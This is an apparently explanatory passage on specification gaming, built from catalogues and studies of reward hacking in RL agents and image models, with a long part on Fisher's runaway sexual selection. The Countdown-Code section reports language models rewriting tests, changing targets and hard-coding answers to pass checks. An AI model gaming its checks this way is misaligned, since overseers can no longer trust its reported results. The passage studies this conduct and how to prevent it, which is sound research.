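### A second reward for image models

Adding a reward can also slow exploitation. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) studies image generators that work by removing random noise in steps. One of its rewards, GenEval, checks whether an image contains the objects and arrangement the prompt describes. Models trained on GenEval alone soon produced the right objects against simplified or missing backgrounds.

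When Liang and colleagues added a reward based on human preferences, the images kept the requested objects and had richer scenes. They report that the second reward delayed reward hacking and made it less severe. Shortcuts could still take over with long enough training, so the researchers recommend stopping early.

The only evidence for the delay is example images, with no measurement of when the decline began. The second reward may also have slowed optimization as a whole. In a related experiment with three rewards, the older of two image models reached a GenEval score of 0.50, versus 0.64 when trained on GenEval alone for the same number of steps. Liang and colleagues found that a KL penalty only slowed training, since models with and without it showed similar hacking at similar rewards. The same comparison for the second reward would show whether it does more than slow training.

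The preference reward covered something that GenEval did not measure, and the model could not earn it with bare backgrounds. The brevity reward was easy to earn without solving the problem, so a model trained on two rewards worked almost entirely on one of them. The number of features in a reward can therefore be very different from the number that the optimizer works on.

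## What catalogues of specification gaming show

Most of the experiments described so far started with a flaw that the researchers suspected or had planted. People discovered other flaws by accident, when they saw a trained system doing something absurd. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) compares such cases to the myth of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and found that his food and drink did too. Three collections of these cases seem like a good place to check whether narrow rewards fail more often than broad ones.

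### How the collections came about

In April 2018, Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, merged several people's lists into a public spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*. It began with about 30 cases and had about 60 two years later. Anyone could submit a case through a form, and Krakovna checks that each one is a clear exploit and not just an odd or poor solution.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve programs or simulated organisms. Such systems copy candidates with random changes and often select them with a fitness function, which serves as a reward. The organizers wrote to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32. Only some of these concern gaming; others describe solutions that were better than anyone expected or that resemble ones found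 in nature.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to machine learning as a whole. Of its 26 anecdotes, 16 are new accounts from the scientists involved and 10 come from the public record. It mostly leaves out tests staged to see whether a model would misbehave.

The three collections are far from independent. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune led the 2018 collection and, like Krakovna, co-authored the 2026 one. At least a dozen of the spreadsheet's entries come from Lehman and colleagues, and at least five of the 26 anecdotes in the 2026 collection were already in the spreadsheet. Adding the three totals would count many cases twice.

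### Eight cases

The best-known case is an agent that OpenAI researchers trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, with the game's score as the reward. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, so the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets that kept reappearing. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet its average score was 20% higher than human players'. Dharna and colleagues class this as a flaw in the reward but note that the same reward might have worked on a course without the lagoon.

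In a 2017 task, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded it when the bottom face of the red block was above a certain height. The robot learned to turn the block upside down, which raises the bottom face without any stacking.

In 1994, Karl Sims bred virtual creatures for speed, measured as the horizontal velocity of each creature's centre of mass. The creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. In 2018, a quite different optimizer, reinforcement learning, found nearly the same exploit when an agent that could redesign its own body grew extremely long legs and fell forward to reach its goal.

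The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit, produced two exploits under different rewards. When the designers rewarded damage to enemy units, the agents learned to spare opponents whose shields grow back, wait for the shields to recover, and damage them again. In experiments without such intermediate rewards, the agents moved their units outside the area where they could control them. The game's built-in program then took over and fought competently, which raised the reward. Simplifying the reward removed the incentive to damage shields repeatedly, but the agents could still gain reward by leaving the control area.

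A reward with several parts can also fail. In 2002, Bird and Layzell tried to evolve a circuit that oscillates 25,000 times a second without the capacitors engineers would normally use. Their fitness function rewarded any measurable output, closeness to the target frequency, and steadiness. One circuit earned a near-perfect score but did not oscillate stably. Its tracks acted as an antenna, and it amplified radio signals from nearby computers that were steady enough over the 2-millisecond sample to score well. All three parts of the reward measured the output without checking where it came from, so one trick could satisfy them all.

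*Specification Gaming Examples* contains two more rewards of this kind. One designer rewarded a simulated cyclist for staying upright and for progress towards a goal, but did not penalize moving away from it, so the cyclist rode in circles around the goal. Another rewarded a robot vacuum cleaner for speed and penalized it for hitting its bumper sensors, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back. In both cases the second feature was sensible but measured only half of what the designer intended.

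One task in the dungeon game NetHack is to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Klissarov and colleagues gave their agent extra rewards for what a language model judged to be progress. The agent succeeded 40% of the time, far better than earlier methods, but it never left the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold and began to hallucinate, which makes monsters change appearance at random. When a monster beside the agent happened to look like the Oracle, the environment recorded a success. Earlier agents had not found this exploit, and the researchers suspect that the extra guidance made the search strong enough to find it.

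The language-model case also comes from OpenAI, where a team accidentally overoptimized a model against a reward model for positive sentiment. The model's stories moved towards a wedding party, whatever their opening. Paul Christiano, who led the team, suggested that the reward model measured sentiment poorly and had more confidence in its ratings of weddings than of other happy events. Many features can make a story positive, but the policy relied almost entirely on one. The two-feature model would have predicted a shift in all of them, in proportion to their variance.

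A narrow reward can also work very well. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned the board game Go by playing for wins, with no credit for good shape or sound style. In 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game broke a convention that players learn as children. Its designers only wanted it to win games, so the reward left out nothing they cared about. The environment still had to be set up correctly. When a programmer reimplemented AlphaGo and allowed passing as a move, the new system learned to pass forever.

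| Case | What earned reward | What the optimizer found | Where the flaw lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Game score | Circling among three returning targets | Reward |
| Lego stacking | Height of the red block's bottom face | Turning the block over | Reward |
| Evolved creatures | Speed of the centre of mass | Growing tall and falling over | Reward |
| StarCraft battles | Damage to enemies; in other runs, no intermediate rewards | Letting shields recover; leaving the controlled area | Reward; environment |
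| Evolved oscillator | Output, correct frequency and steadiness | Amplifying nearby radio signals | Mainly environment |
| NetHack | Standing beside the Oracle, plus signs of progress | Hallucinating an Oracle | Reward's test for success |
| Story writing | Positive sentiment | Ending up at a wedding | Reward |
| Go | Winning | New and stronger play | None found in AlphaGo |

The last column is partly a matter of convention. Dharna and colleagues say the line between environmental flaws and reward flaws is fuzzy, and they sometimes classify a case by how the researchers fixed it. The StarCraft designers changed the boundary of the battlefield, so the runaway units count as an environmental flaw. If the designers had penalized leaving the area instead, the same behaviour would have counted as a reward flaw.

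The oscillator and the cyclist show that adding features does not guarantee safety, and Go shows that a single feature can be enough. In all the failures, the optimizer could raise the score through something that the designers had not thought to measure or forbid. Designers can sometimes prevent this without changing the reward. An agent controlling the plasma in a fusion reactor kept it stable but strained the machine by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose. The team removed those coils from the agent's options and retrained it successfully. This is the remedy from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, which is to stop the optimizer from affecting what the reward omits. Here it was applied to a single attribute, which the engineers could name once they had seen the problem.

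### Why the cases give no rate

Readers can't tell from these collections how often narrow rewards fail, because a narrow reward that worked without incident would not qualify for any of them. Lehman and colleagues and Dharna and colleagues both asked for stories in which a system surprised its builders, and Krakovna includes only exploits. The 2026 collection does include AlphaGo, but for an astonishing move, not as part of a count of narrow rewards that caused no trouble.

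Suppose developers build 1,000 systems with narrow rewards and 100 with broad ones, and that 5% of the narrow rewards and 10% of the broad ones fail. A complete catalogue of failures would contain 50 narrow rewards and 10 broad ones. Each narrow reward is half as likely to fail as a broad one, but a reader of the catalogue might conclude that narrow rewards are five times as dangerous.

Choosing examples because they are surprising may also favour concentrated exploits. Anyone who sees a boat going in circles knows that something has gone wrong. A chat assistant that slightly overuses sixteen small habits may do as much harm, but people are less likely to report it. The catalogues could therefore make exploitation look more concentrated than it usually is.

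The cases provide even less evidence about speed. The spreadsheet has no columns for the amount of training or the number of features in the reward. Most accounts describe the behaviour at the end of a run, and it may have started a few steps or millions of steps earlier. The NetHack case suggests that stronger search can find an exploit that weaker search misses, but it compares different methods, not different amounts of optimization with the same method.

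Lehman and colleagues also warn of hindsight bias. An exploit usually looks obvious once somebody has explained it, so people can easily overestimate how well counting the features in a reward would have predicted the danger. To test that, researchers would have to choose the rewards first and report all the results, including the uninteresting ones.

### Nine flawed rewards and growing capability

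In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and measured the true reward separately.

The proxies had three kinds of flaw. Misweighted proxies count the same things as the true reward but give some of them too little weight. Proxies with ontological flaws use a different measure of the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time. Proxies with scope flaws measure only part of the system, as when a city monitors traffic only on its highways.

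The main test varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting. A proxy counted as harmful if the true reward fell as the networks grew.

| Kind of flaw | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Different measure | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Restricted scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 4 |

Four of the nine flawed proxies thus did no harm in this test, a kind of result that catalogues never include. The table also gives weak evidence that wrong weights are safer than missing or substituted measures. Harm occurred in one of the four cases with wrong weights, compared with four of the five others. With so few cases, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would come up one time in six even if the kind of flaw made no difference.

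The count also depends on how the researchers increase capability, because a proxy that seems safe under one method can still fail under another. In Riverraid, a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement did no harm as the networks grew. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on a proxy with this flaw, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

The clearest sudden change occurred in the traffic simulation, where the agent controlled some of the cars that had to merge from a ramp onto a busy highway. The true reward depended on commuting time, but the proxy used average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

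Stopping the merging car can raise the proxy, average speed. Suppose that 20 cars on the highway would travel at 20 metres per second if left alone, and that letting one car merge slows all 21 to 18. If the merging car stops instead, the average is 20 × 20/21, or about 19, but that car never reaches its destination. No intermediate policy has to look much worse than the one before it, so measurements on smaller networks gave little warning.

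In the pandemic simulation, larger networks trained on the proxy that left out political cost imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see many signs of illness. This kept both infections and average restrictions low but was likely to be unpopular.

The diabetes proxy measured the patient's medical risk, while the true reward was the expected cost of treatment. An emergency visit for low blood sugar cost about $1,350 and a unit of insulin $0.32, so preventing one visit would pay for roughly 4,200 units. Larger networks reduced the risk further, but they used so much more insulin that treatment cost more overall, and the true reward fell gradually. Whether this counts as exploitation depends on the patient, since someone with good insurance might prefer the lower risk.

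One proxy did not cause the expected trouble because the easiest way to raise it also raised the true reward. In another version of Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and took the game score as the true reward. Larger networks shot less but flew better, and they earned points by passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

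Pan and colleagues also checked whether the harmful proxies were simply bad measures of the true reward. Across 30 runs of each trained agent, the proxy and the true reward were usually strongly positively correlated, even where larger networks did worse on the true reward. The correlation was negative only for the traffic proxy based on average speed. A high correlation across an agent's current behaviours is therefore weak evidence that the proxy will track the true reward in behaviours the agent has yet to discover.

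These sudden drops differ from the smooth curves that Gao and colleagues fitted to learned reward models. Averaging over many prompts can hide abrupt changes on individual prompts. Also, both policy sizes that Gao and colleagues compared could already write passable answers, whereas some of Pan and colleagues' smallest networks may have been unable to represent the exploit.

The results from Pan and colleagues show that capability can determine when a flawed proxy fails, but not whether a narrower proxy would fail with less capability. Testing that would require a controlled change in the number of features. Pan and colleagues varied the kind of flaw instead, and even proxies for the same true reward differed in more than the number of features they counted.

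### When a passing test stands in for correctness

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied the onset of gaming in language models, using a proxy with only one feature apart from a small reward for correct formatting. The model has to combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It receives a file for its solution and a file with the test that checks it, and it returns edited versions of both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true objective is a correct expression for the original problem. The researchers can check this exactly but never use it in training.

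The model can cheat by rewriting the test so it always passes, or by changing the numbers or the target to fit an expression it has already found. An answer counts as gaming if the test passes but the expression is wrong.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, directly on this reward using GRPO. Only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the arithmetic, even though the loophole was open throughout. Anecdotes leave out uneventful cases like these six runs and the harmless proxies in Pan and colleagues' study.

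The results changed when the models were first fine-tuned on example solutions. The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were cheats, because o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it was stuck. Models fine-tuned on the full set still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but some began to do so within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80% to 90% during training and over 96% in the final evaluation, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

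To separate the share of cheats from the amount of data, the team then fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheats. In all three models tested, gaming started latest with 5%, but the share's effect on the final level of gaming varied by model. Llama-3.2-3B ended at about 80% with every share, so the share changed only how soon it got there. Qwen2.5-3B ended at about 19% with the smallest share and 45% to 52% with the larger ones.

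The starting frequency of a cheat probably matters so much because GRPO can reinforce a cheat only if one appears among the sampled answers. Khalifa and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem. If a model cheats once in a thousand answers, fewer than 1% of those groups of eight contain a cheat, compared with about a third if it cheats in 5% of answers. Similarly, training in the two-feature model cannot reinforce a feature that never varies.

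Each model also relied almost entirely on one way of cheating, although both ways were open to both models. When Qwen2.5-7B cheated after studying the examples, it almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B, after reinforcement learning alone, cheated only by changing the target. Any passing test earned a reward of 1, so finding a second cheat would not increase the reward of a model that already had a reliable one.

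What the models learned also carried over to other programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues had another language model judge which solutions were cheats among those that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a standard set of coding tasks. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share judged to be cheats rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% afterwards. The usual method was to write the expected answers into the code, which is neither of the cheats from the arithmetic task. The judge agreed only moderately to substantially with human reviewers, so the exact figures are uncertain.

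The team tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B. A strict instruction not to tamper with the test stopped the cheating, but correct answers also fell to zero. Subtracting between 0.25 and 0.75 points for a detected cheat worked better: it held cheating below 20% while correct answers kept increasing. The penalty adds a second feature to the reward, and in this task comparing the files before and after is enough to measure it. Some incentive to cheat remains, because a cheat still earns more than a failure. When every other answer in a group fails, GRPO cancels the penalty, just as it can cancel a smaller weight on an easy reward.

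The best result came from deleting the cheats from the examples before fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then used the same reward, with the same loophole, but gaming stayed near zero while the share of correct answers reached about 78%. The same narrow proxy thus led to almost constant cheating or almost none, depending on fewer than 200 fine-tuning examples.

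## Fisher's runaway selection on ornaments

In *Countdown-Code*, the models changed while the reward stayed the same. In 1915, and more fully in 1930, the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher described a process in which the selector changes too. He wanted to explain ornaments such as the peacock's tail, which takes a lot of energy to grow and makes the bird less agile. Charles Darwin had argued that males evolve such ornaments because females prefer them, but he took the preference for granted. Lande and Arnold (1985) credit Fisher with proposing how the preference could evolve, even where males give their young nothing but genes.

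### How an ornament and a preference grow together

Fisher's argument starts with an ornament that is a useful proxy. Suppose peacocks with slightly longer tails also tend to be slightly healthier. Females who prefer long tails then have healthier young on average, so the preference spreads. Once the preference is common, a long tail wins a male more mates whether or not he is healthy. His sons inherit the tail and attract more mates in turn, while his daughters inherit their mother's preference. Fisher expected the tail and the preference to grow together, faster and faster, until the harm to males' survival outweighed the gain in mates.

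For this to work, genes for the ornament and genes for the preference must tend to occur in the same animals. In 1982, Mark Kirkpatrick modelled this link with two genes, one for each trait. Suppose every animal carries one copy of each gene. Half the population has the long-tail version and, independently, half has the version that makes females prefer long tails. Females with the preference always mate with long-tailed males, and the others mate at random. Each offspring gets each gene from either parent with equal chance. In the next generation, 69% of the animals with the preference version also have the long-tail version, compared with 56% of the rest. Mate choice alone links the genes this way, even if they are on different chromosomes. Anything that then makes long tails more common also makes the preference more common.

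For any frequency of the preference, there can be a frequency of long tails at which long-tailed males' mating success exactly makes up for their worse survival. *Geography, assortative mating, and the effects of sexual selection on speciation* notes that the model therefore has a line of possible end points instead of a single one. But a tail controlled by one gene can't keep growing once every male has the long version. For this reason, Mead and Arnold (2004), in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, turn to models in which many genes affect each trait.

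### The condition for running away

Lande (1981) built the first such model. The ornament and the preference are both quantities with a bell-shaped distribution, and they change each generation by

change in average ornament = ½ × G × β

change in average preference = ½ × B × β

β is the strength of selection on the ornament, G is the ornament's genetic variance, and B is the genetic covariance between ornament and preference. The half appears because selection acts only on males. Nothing selects the preference directly. It changes only because of its genetic link to the ornament, which makes it a correlated response, like the loss of fertility in cows bred for milk.

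How β depends on the two averages depends on how females choose. Moore, McGlothlin and Wolf (2021), in *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition*, give a simple version of Lande's results, which corresponds to

β = b × y − c × z

Here z is how far the average ornament exceeds the best size for survival, y is the average preference, b is the strength of sexual selection, and c is the strength of natural selection against the ornament. Selection stops wherever z = (b/c) × y, which is Lande's line of equilibria.

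Putting the three equations together, β changes each generation by a factor of 1 + ½ × (b × B − c × G). It shrinks to zero if this factor is below one, and the population settles on the line. It grows without limit if

(B / G) × b > c

For a runaway to occur, the preference must strengthen fast enough as the ornament grows for the added mating advantage to outpace the added harm to survival.

Suppose b is 0.4, c is 0.2 and G is 1. A runaway then requires B above 0.5. The tail starts at its best length for survival, and the average preference starts at 1. In the first generation β is 0.4, so the tail grows by 0.2 regardless of B. If B is 0.25, the preference rises to 1.05 and β falls to 0.4 × 1.05 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.38. If B is 0.75, the preference rises to 1.15 and β rises to 0.42. The table also includes a case with no genetic link, where the preference stays at 1.

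| Generation | Tail, B = 0 | Tail, B = 0.25 | Preference, B = 0.25 | Tail, B = 0.75 | Preference, B = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.05 | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 1.10 | 0.41 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.61 | 1.40 | 2.52 | 2.89 |
| 20 | 1.76 | 2.57 | 1.64 | 6.61 | 5.96 |
| 50 | 1.99 | 3.69 | 1.92 | 41.9 | 32.4 |
| Final value | 2 | 4 | 2 | None | None |

After two generations, tails are almost the same length in all three populations, so an observer could not tell that early which population would run away. Survival starts to fall in the first generation in all three. The genetic link does not affect when the decline starts, but it makes the decline faster and the final loss larger.

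Male survival can still fall sharply in a population that reaches a stable equilibrium. Suppose the logarithm of survival falls by ½ × c × z², where z is the tail's distance from the ideal length and c is 0.2. Males with a z of 2 then survive 67% as often as males with the ideal tail, and males with a z of 4 only 20% as often. Mead and Arnold point out that a stable outcome can exaggerate an ornament just as a runaway can. They suspect that stable outcomes are more common in nature, because they require less extreme genetic values.

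The kind of preference also matters. In another version of Lande's model, each female has a favourite tail length and is less likely to accept a male the further his tail is from that length. Uyeda, Arnold and colleagues (2009), in *Drift promotes speciation by sexual selection*, give the condition for a runaway as B/G > 1 + α, where α is small if sexual selection is strong compared with natural selection. Their simulations used settings they considered realistic, with α between 0.05 and 0.8 and a genetic correlation between ornament and preference of 0.6 to 0.9. If the ornament and the preference have equal genetic variance, B/G equals this correlation, which can't exceed 1, so a runaway is impossible. Even with the most favourable of these settings, the preference would need 1.36 times the ornament's genetic variance.

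In *Runaway sexual selection when female preferences are directly selected*, Hall, Kirkpatrick and West (2000) also found that preferences for a fixed size need very large differences between females to cause a runaway. Open-ended preferences, where more is always better, were particularly prone to runaway.

Ornaments can change even when the line is stable. No point on the line is better than another, so chance can move a population along it. Uyeda and colleagues' simulations show that two fairly large populations can drift so far apart in this way that they rarely interbreed. Chance can therefore determine which ornament females end up preferring.

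### What stops a runaway

A tail forty times its normal variation is impossible, so something must stop the growth. Tazzyman, Iwasa and Pomiankowski (2013), in *Signaling efficacy drives the evolution of larger sexual ornaments by sexual selection*, expect survival to fall more and more steeply as an ornament moves away from the best size for survival. In the example, subtracting 0.001 × z³ from β represents this effect. It hardly changes a short tail, which with B at 0.25 stops at about 3.6 instead of 4. With B at 0.75, it stops the tail at about 11.6.

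Being choosy can also reduce how many offspring a female has, for instance if she spends time comparing males. Day (2000), in *Sexual selection and the evolution of costly female preferences*, notes that in models of Fisher's process, any such reduction, however small, prevents both the preference and the ornament from evolving. They disappear slowly. Suppose B is 0.25, the preference also has a genetic variance of 1, and a preference of 2 reduces a female's offspring by 2%. The population first moves close to the line of equilibria, as before. Selection against choosy females then shrinks the preference and the tail by about 1% per generation, so both halve in about 70 generations.

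Day regards this sensitivity to a tiny cost as a weakness of the models, and researchers have since found several ways for costly preferences to last, including mutation. Tazzyman and colleagues describe earlier models in which mutations shrink a complex ornament more often than they enlarge it. Choosing a male with a large ornament then helps a female avoid passing on these mutations. In the example, if mutation shortens the tail by 0.01 per generation, the preference settles at 0.5 and the tail at 0.9, instead of both disappearing.

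Hall and colleagues found that a runaway can still happen despite costs if the females with the strongest preferences mate consistently enough with the males with the largest ornaments. Bailey and Moore (2012), in *Runaway sexual selection without genetic correlations*, report that costs usually replace the line of equilibria with a single point, but that runaways remain possible in many models.

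The process also needs genetic variation. Lande assumed that mutation replaces whatever variation selection removes, and Mead and Arnold say the evidence for such stability is mixed. If G and B both fell by half, a runaway would continue, because the condition depends only on their ratio, but at half the rate. If B alone fell from 0.75 to below 0.5, the runaway would stop. This could happen because reproduction reshuffles genes, which breaks up the link that mate choice creates. *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating* simulated mate choice and put the resulting variances and covariances into Lande's formula. Under one of its mate-choice rules, the condition for a runaway did not hold in any run.

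### Ornaments as signals of quality

The rival explanation is that the ornament remains a good proxy. In 1975, the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that females can trust an ornament because it is a handicap. A peacock that survives with an enormous tail must be in good condition. Zahavi later presented this handicap principle as an explanation of all honest signals between animals.

Biologists were sceptical until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a model in which honest signals evolve because growing a larger ornament harms weak males more than strong ones. Suppose an ornament of size s increases a male's fitness by s through extra matings and reduces it by s²/(2q) through the burden of growing it, where q is his quality. His net gain is then largest when s = q. A male of quality 2 grows an ornament of 2, and a male of quality 1 grows an ornament of 1, for a net gain of 0.5. If the weaker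 male grew an ornament of 2, his net gain would be zero. Each male therefore does best with an ornament that matches his quality, so ornament size accurately indicates quality.

Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Grafen's model does not support Zahavi's idea, although Grafen and most biologists thought it did. Zahavi claimed that signals are honest because they are wasteful. In Grafen's model, each male makes the most efficient investment for his condition and wastes nothing. Signals stay honest because of the extra cost a weak male would incur by exaggerating, not because of the cost honest males incur. Penn and Számadó add that later models produced honest signals through differences in benefits instead of costs, so high costs are neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. They conclude that the handicap principle has no theoretical or empirical support,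 but accept that many ornaments reflect a male's condition.

Fisher's process can operate even when ornaments indicate quality. Females who choose for quality also create a genetic link between preference and ornament, so Mead and Arnold consider it misleading to present the two explanations as alternatives. They also report an argument that selection for quality adds little. A preference affects the quality of offspring only through the ornament, so a weak connection at either step weakens the whole effect. If the preference correlated at 0.3 with the mate's ornament, and the ornament correlated at 0.3 with his overall fitness, the combined correlation would be only 0.09.

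### One ornament or several

Many male birds have more than one ornament. In 1993, Anders Møller and Andrew Pomiankowski set out three possible reasons: each ornament could indicate a different aspect of quality, several could indicate the same quality so that errors in one matter less, or most could be unreliable signals that exist only because females prefer them.

Pomiankowski and Yoh Iwasa then modelled preferences for several ornaments at once, in work summarized by Mead and Arnold. In the 1993 model, Fisher's process easily produced several arbitrary ornaments, even when being choosy reduced a female's fitness. In the 1994 model, where ornaments indicated quality, the evolution of one could prevent others from evolving. Mead and Arnold infer that birds such as grouse, whose males display together in groups, probably have some ornaments that do not indicate quality.

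Whether females evolve a preference for one ornament or both depends on how much judging one makes it harder to judge the other. Suppose that each unit of preference for an ornament raises a female's fitness by 1, that a preference of strength p lowers it by ½ × p², and that having two preferences lowers it by a further k × p₁ × p₂. If k is zero, judging one ornament makes it no harder to judge the other, and both preferences evolve to 1. If k is 0.5, both evolve to 0.67. If k is 2, a female who already has a preference of 1 for one ornament would gain 1 unit of fitness but lose 2 for each unit of preference for the other, so only one preference evolves. Females keep preferring whichever ornament they preferred first, even if the other would have been just as useful.

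Ornaments that indicate the same quality are also partly redundant. Suppose quality has a variance of 1, and each ornament indicates it with an independent error of variance 0.25. By the formula for averaging judges, 80% of what a female gains by choosing on one ornament is real quality, and 89% if she averages two. The second ornament adds little, so even a small extra drawback can outweigh the benefit. Arbitrary ornaments may coexist more easily because they do not overlap, since each one makes a female's sons attractive for a separate reason.

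One arbitrary preference can still make it harder for another to spread. *The role of sexual preferences in intrasexual female competition* simulated females who compete for the males they prefer. Once one preference had spread through the whole population, a second had to be stronger to spread, because few males had both traits and females competed for them. Two preferences that appeared at the same time spread more easily.

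Concentrating a female's limited attention on one trait can help survival. *Which cues are sexy?* models female preferences for two male traits, one that improves survival and one that is neutral. If choosing takes little effort and females can easily attend to two traits, they evolve a preference for both. If choosing takes a lot of effort and they start by attending equally to both, they end up preferring only the trait that improves survival, so the concentration does no harm.

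For arbitrary ornaments, concentration makes a runaway more likely. In Tazzyman and colleagues' model, the genetic link is itself stronger when the preference has a larger effect on mating success. If a is the size of that effect, H is the preference's genetic variance, and an ornament of size z costs c × z², a runaway requires

¼ × a² × H > c

Suppose a and H are both 1 and c is 0.1. The left side is 0.25, so a single ornament runs away, and with G at 1 selection on it grows by 15% per generation. If females divided the same attention equally between two independent ornaments, a would be 0.5 for each, the left side would be 0.0625, and neither ornament would run away. Halving the attention quarters the left side because a weaker preference reduces both the mating advantage and the genetic link. If females could judge a second ornament without giving less attention to the first, both ornaments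 would run away.

Real females combine ornaments when choosing mates. Burley, Hamedani and Symanski (2018), in *Mate choice decision rules*, let female zebra finches choose among four males that differed in beak colour, cheek patches and song. A combination of beak colour and cheek patch size predicted pairing success best. In a second experiment, the researchers coloured beaks with markers and trimmed cheek feathers, and the results were consistent with the first. They found no evidence that females relied more on other ornaments when the males' beaks were similar.

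### Why ornaments are usually large

In Lande's model, a female preference for small tails would shrink tails as quickly as a preference for large tails would enlarge them. To see whether ornaments do shrink this way, Tazzyman and colleagues surveyed 148 articles on mate preference in 97 species. Many ornaments, including most courtship displays, could not have become smaller because their best size for survival is zero. But 40 examples involved body parts such as tails and fins, and females clearly preferred larger versions in 34 of them. The other six gave only tentative evidence of a preference for smaller ones. For instance, female swordtail fish preferred males with shorter tail extensions after seeing a predator.

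The team tested three explanations in their model. A lower fitness penalty for preferring large ornaments did not favour exaggeration, because it affected only how fast the preference faded afterwards. A lower penalty for bearing large ornaments allowed a one-way runaway only if the penalty for enlarging the ornament was below ¼ × a² × H and the penalty for shrinking it was above that value. There is no obvious reason for so many species to meet both conditions.

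The explanation that worked best was that females can see and compare large ornaments more easily. The condition contains the square of a, the ornament's effect on mating success, so a 20% larger effect raises the left side by 44%. An ornament therefore becomes easier to enlarge as it grows and harder to reduce as it shrinks, so in the model it could run away only by growing. Selection accumulates in the direction that the selector can detect most easily, whatever the effect on survival.

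Tazzyman, Iwasa and Pomiankowski (2014), in *The handicap process favors exaggerated, rather than reduced, sexual ornaments*, repeated the analysis for ornaments that indicate quality. Ornaments could then settle at a stable size above or below the best size for survival, but the enlarged ones ended up further from it. The result was the same if a male's condition affected large ornaments more than small ones. This explains why the most extreme ornaments are large, but not why small ones are so rare, since both evolve equally often in the model. Researchers may overlook ornaments that have shrunk slightly.

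### Testing the genetic link

If genes for ornaments and preferences are linked, selecting males for an ornament should also change what females prefer. Experimenters can test this by choosing which males breed and leaving the females unselected. Gerald Wilkinson and Paul Reillo did this with stalk-eyed flies, whose females usually prefer males with eyes that are far apart. After the researchers bred from males with a shorter eye span, females in that line preferred shorter eye spans. Uyeda and colleagues cite seven studies in which female preferences changed substantially after a few generations of selection on males. Mead and Arnold list estimates of the link from fruit flies, crickets, guppies and sticklebacks.

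Other studies have found no link. *Variation in signal–preference genetic correlations in Enchenopa treehoppers* (Fowler-Finn, Kilmer and colleagues, 2015) cites a review in which more than 60% of studies detected a link. The share was about 90% where the preference had medium or high genetic variation and zero where it had little or none. This fits Fisher's argument, since daughters cannot inherit differences in preference that have no genetic basis. It also means that an average over all studies is of little use for predicting whether any one species has the link.

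Fowler-Finn and colleagues looked for the genetic link between male signals and female preferences in two species of treehopper, small insects that feed on plants. Males attract females by vibrating the plant stem, and a female who likes the signal answers with her own. The team raised families of full siblings, recorded the sons' signals, and played vibrations at 19 frequencies to the daughters to find each one's favourite. If signal and preference were genetically linked, daughters would tend to prefer high-pitched signals in families where the sons produced them.

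| Species, named after its host plant | Heritability of signal | Heritability of preference | Genetic correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ptelea | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.14 | −0.81 to 0.66 |
| Viburnum | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.35 | −0.72 to 0.70 |

These results neither confirm nor rule out a link. The correlation estimates came from only 15 families in one species and 13 in the other, and their intervals include both strong positive and strong negative correlations. The preferences also had low heritability, and the review had found no links in such cases. Fowler-Finn and colleagues argue that even a weak average correlation could matter, because a few families were very distinctive. In the Ptelea species, the most distinctive families covered almost half the difference between that species and its most similar neighbour.

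Even a clear correlation would show only that the two traits can evolve together. To tell whether a population is undergoing runaway selection, researchers would also need to measure the strength of natural and sexual selection on the ornament and of any selection on the preference. When Mead and Arnold reviewed the field, they knew of no measurements of the strength of direct selection on preferences.

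### A selector that evolves with the trait

Moore and colleagues regard an evolving source of selection as essential to any runaway. With a fixed preference, the tail in the worked example stops at 2, because the penalty for growth eventually matches the unchanging reward. A fixed proxy behaves the same way if the score includes a penalty for raising a feature. When the preference evolves, each increase in the ornament can raise the reward for the next one.

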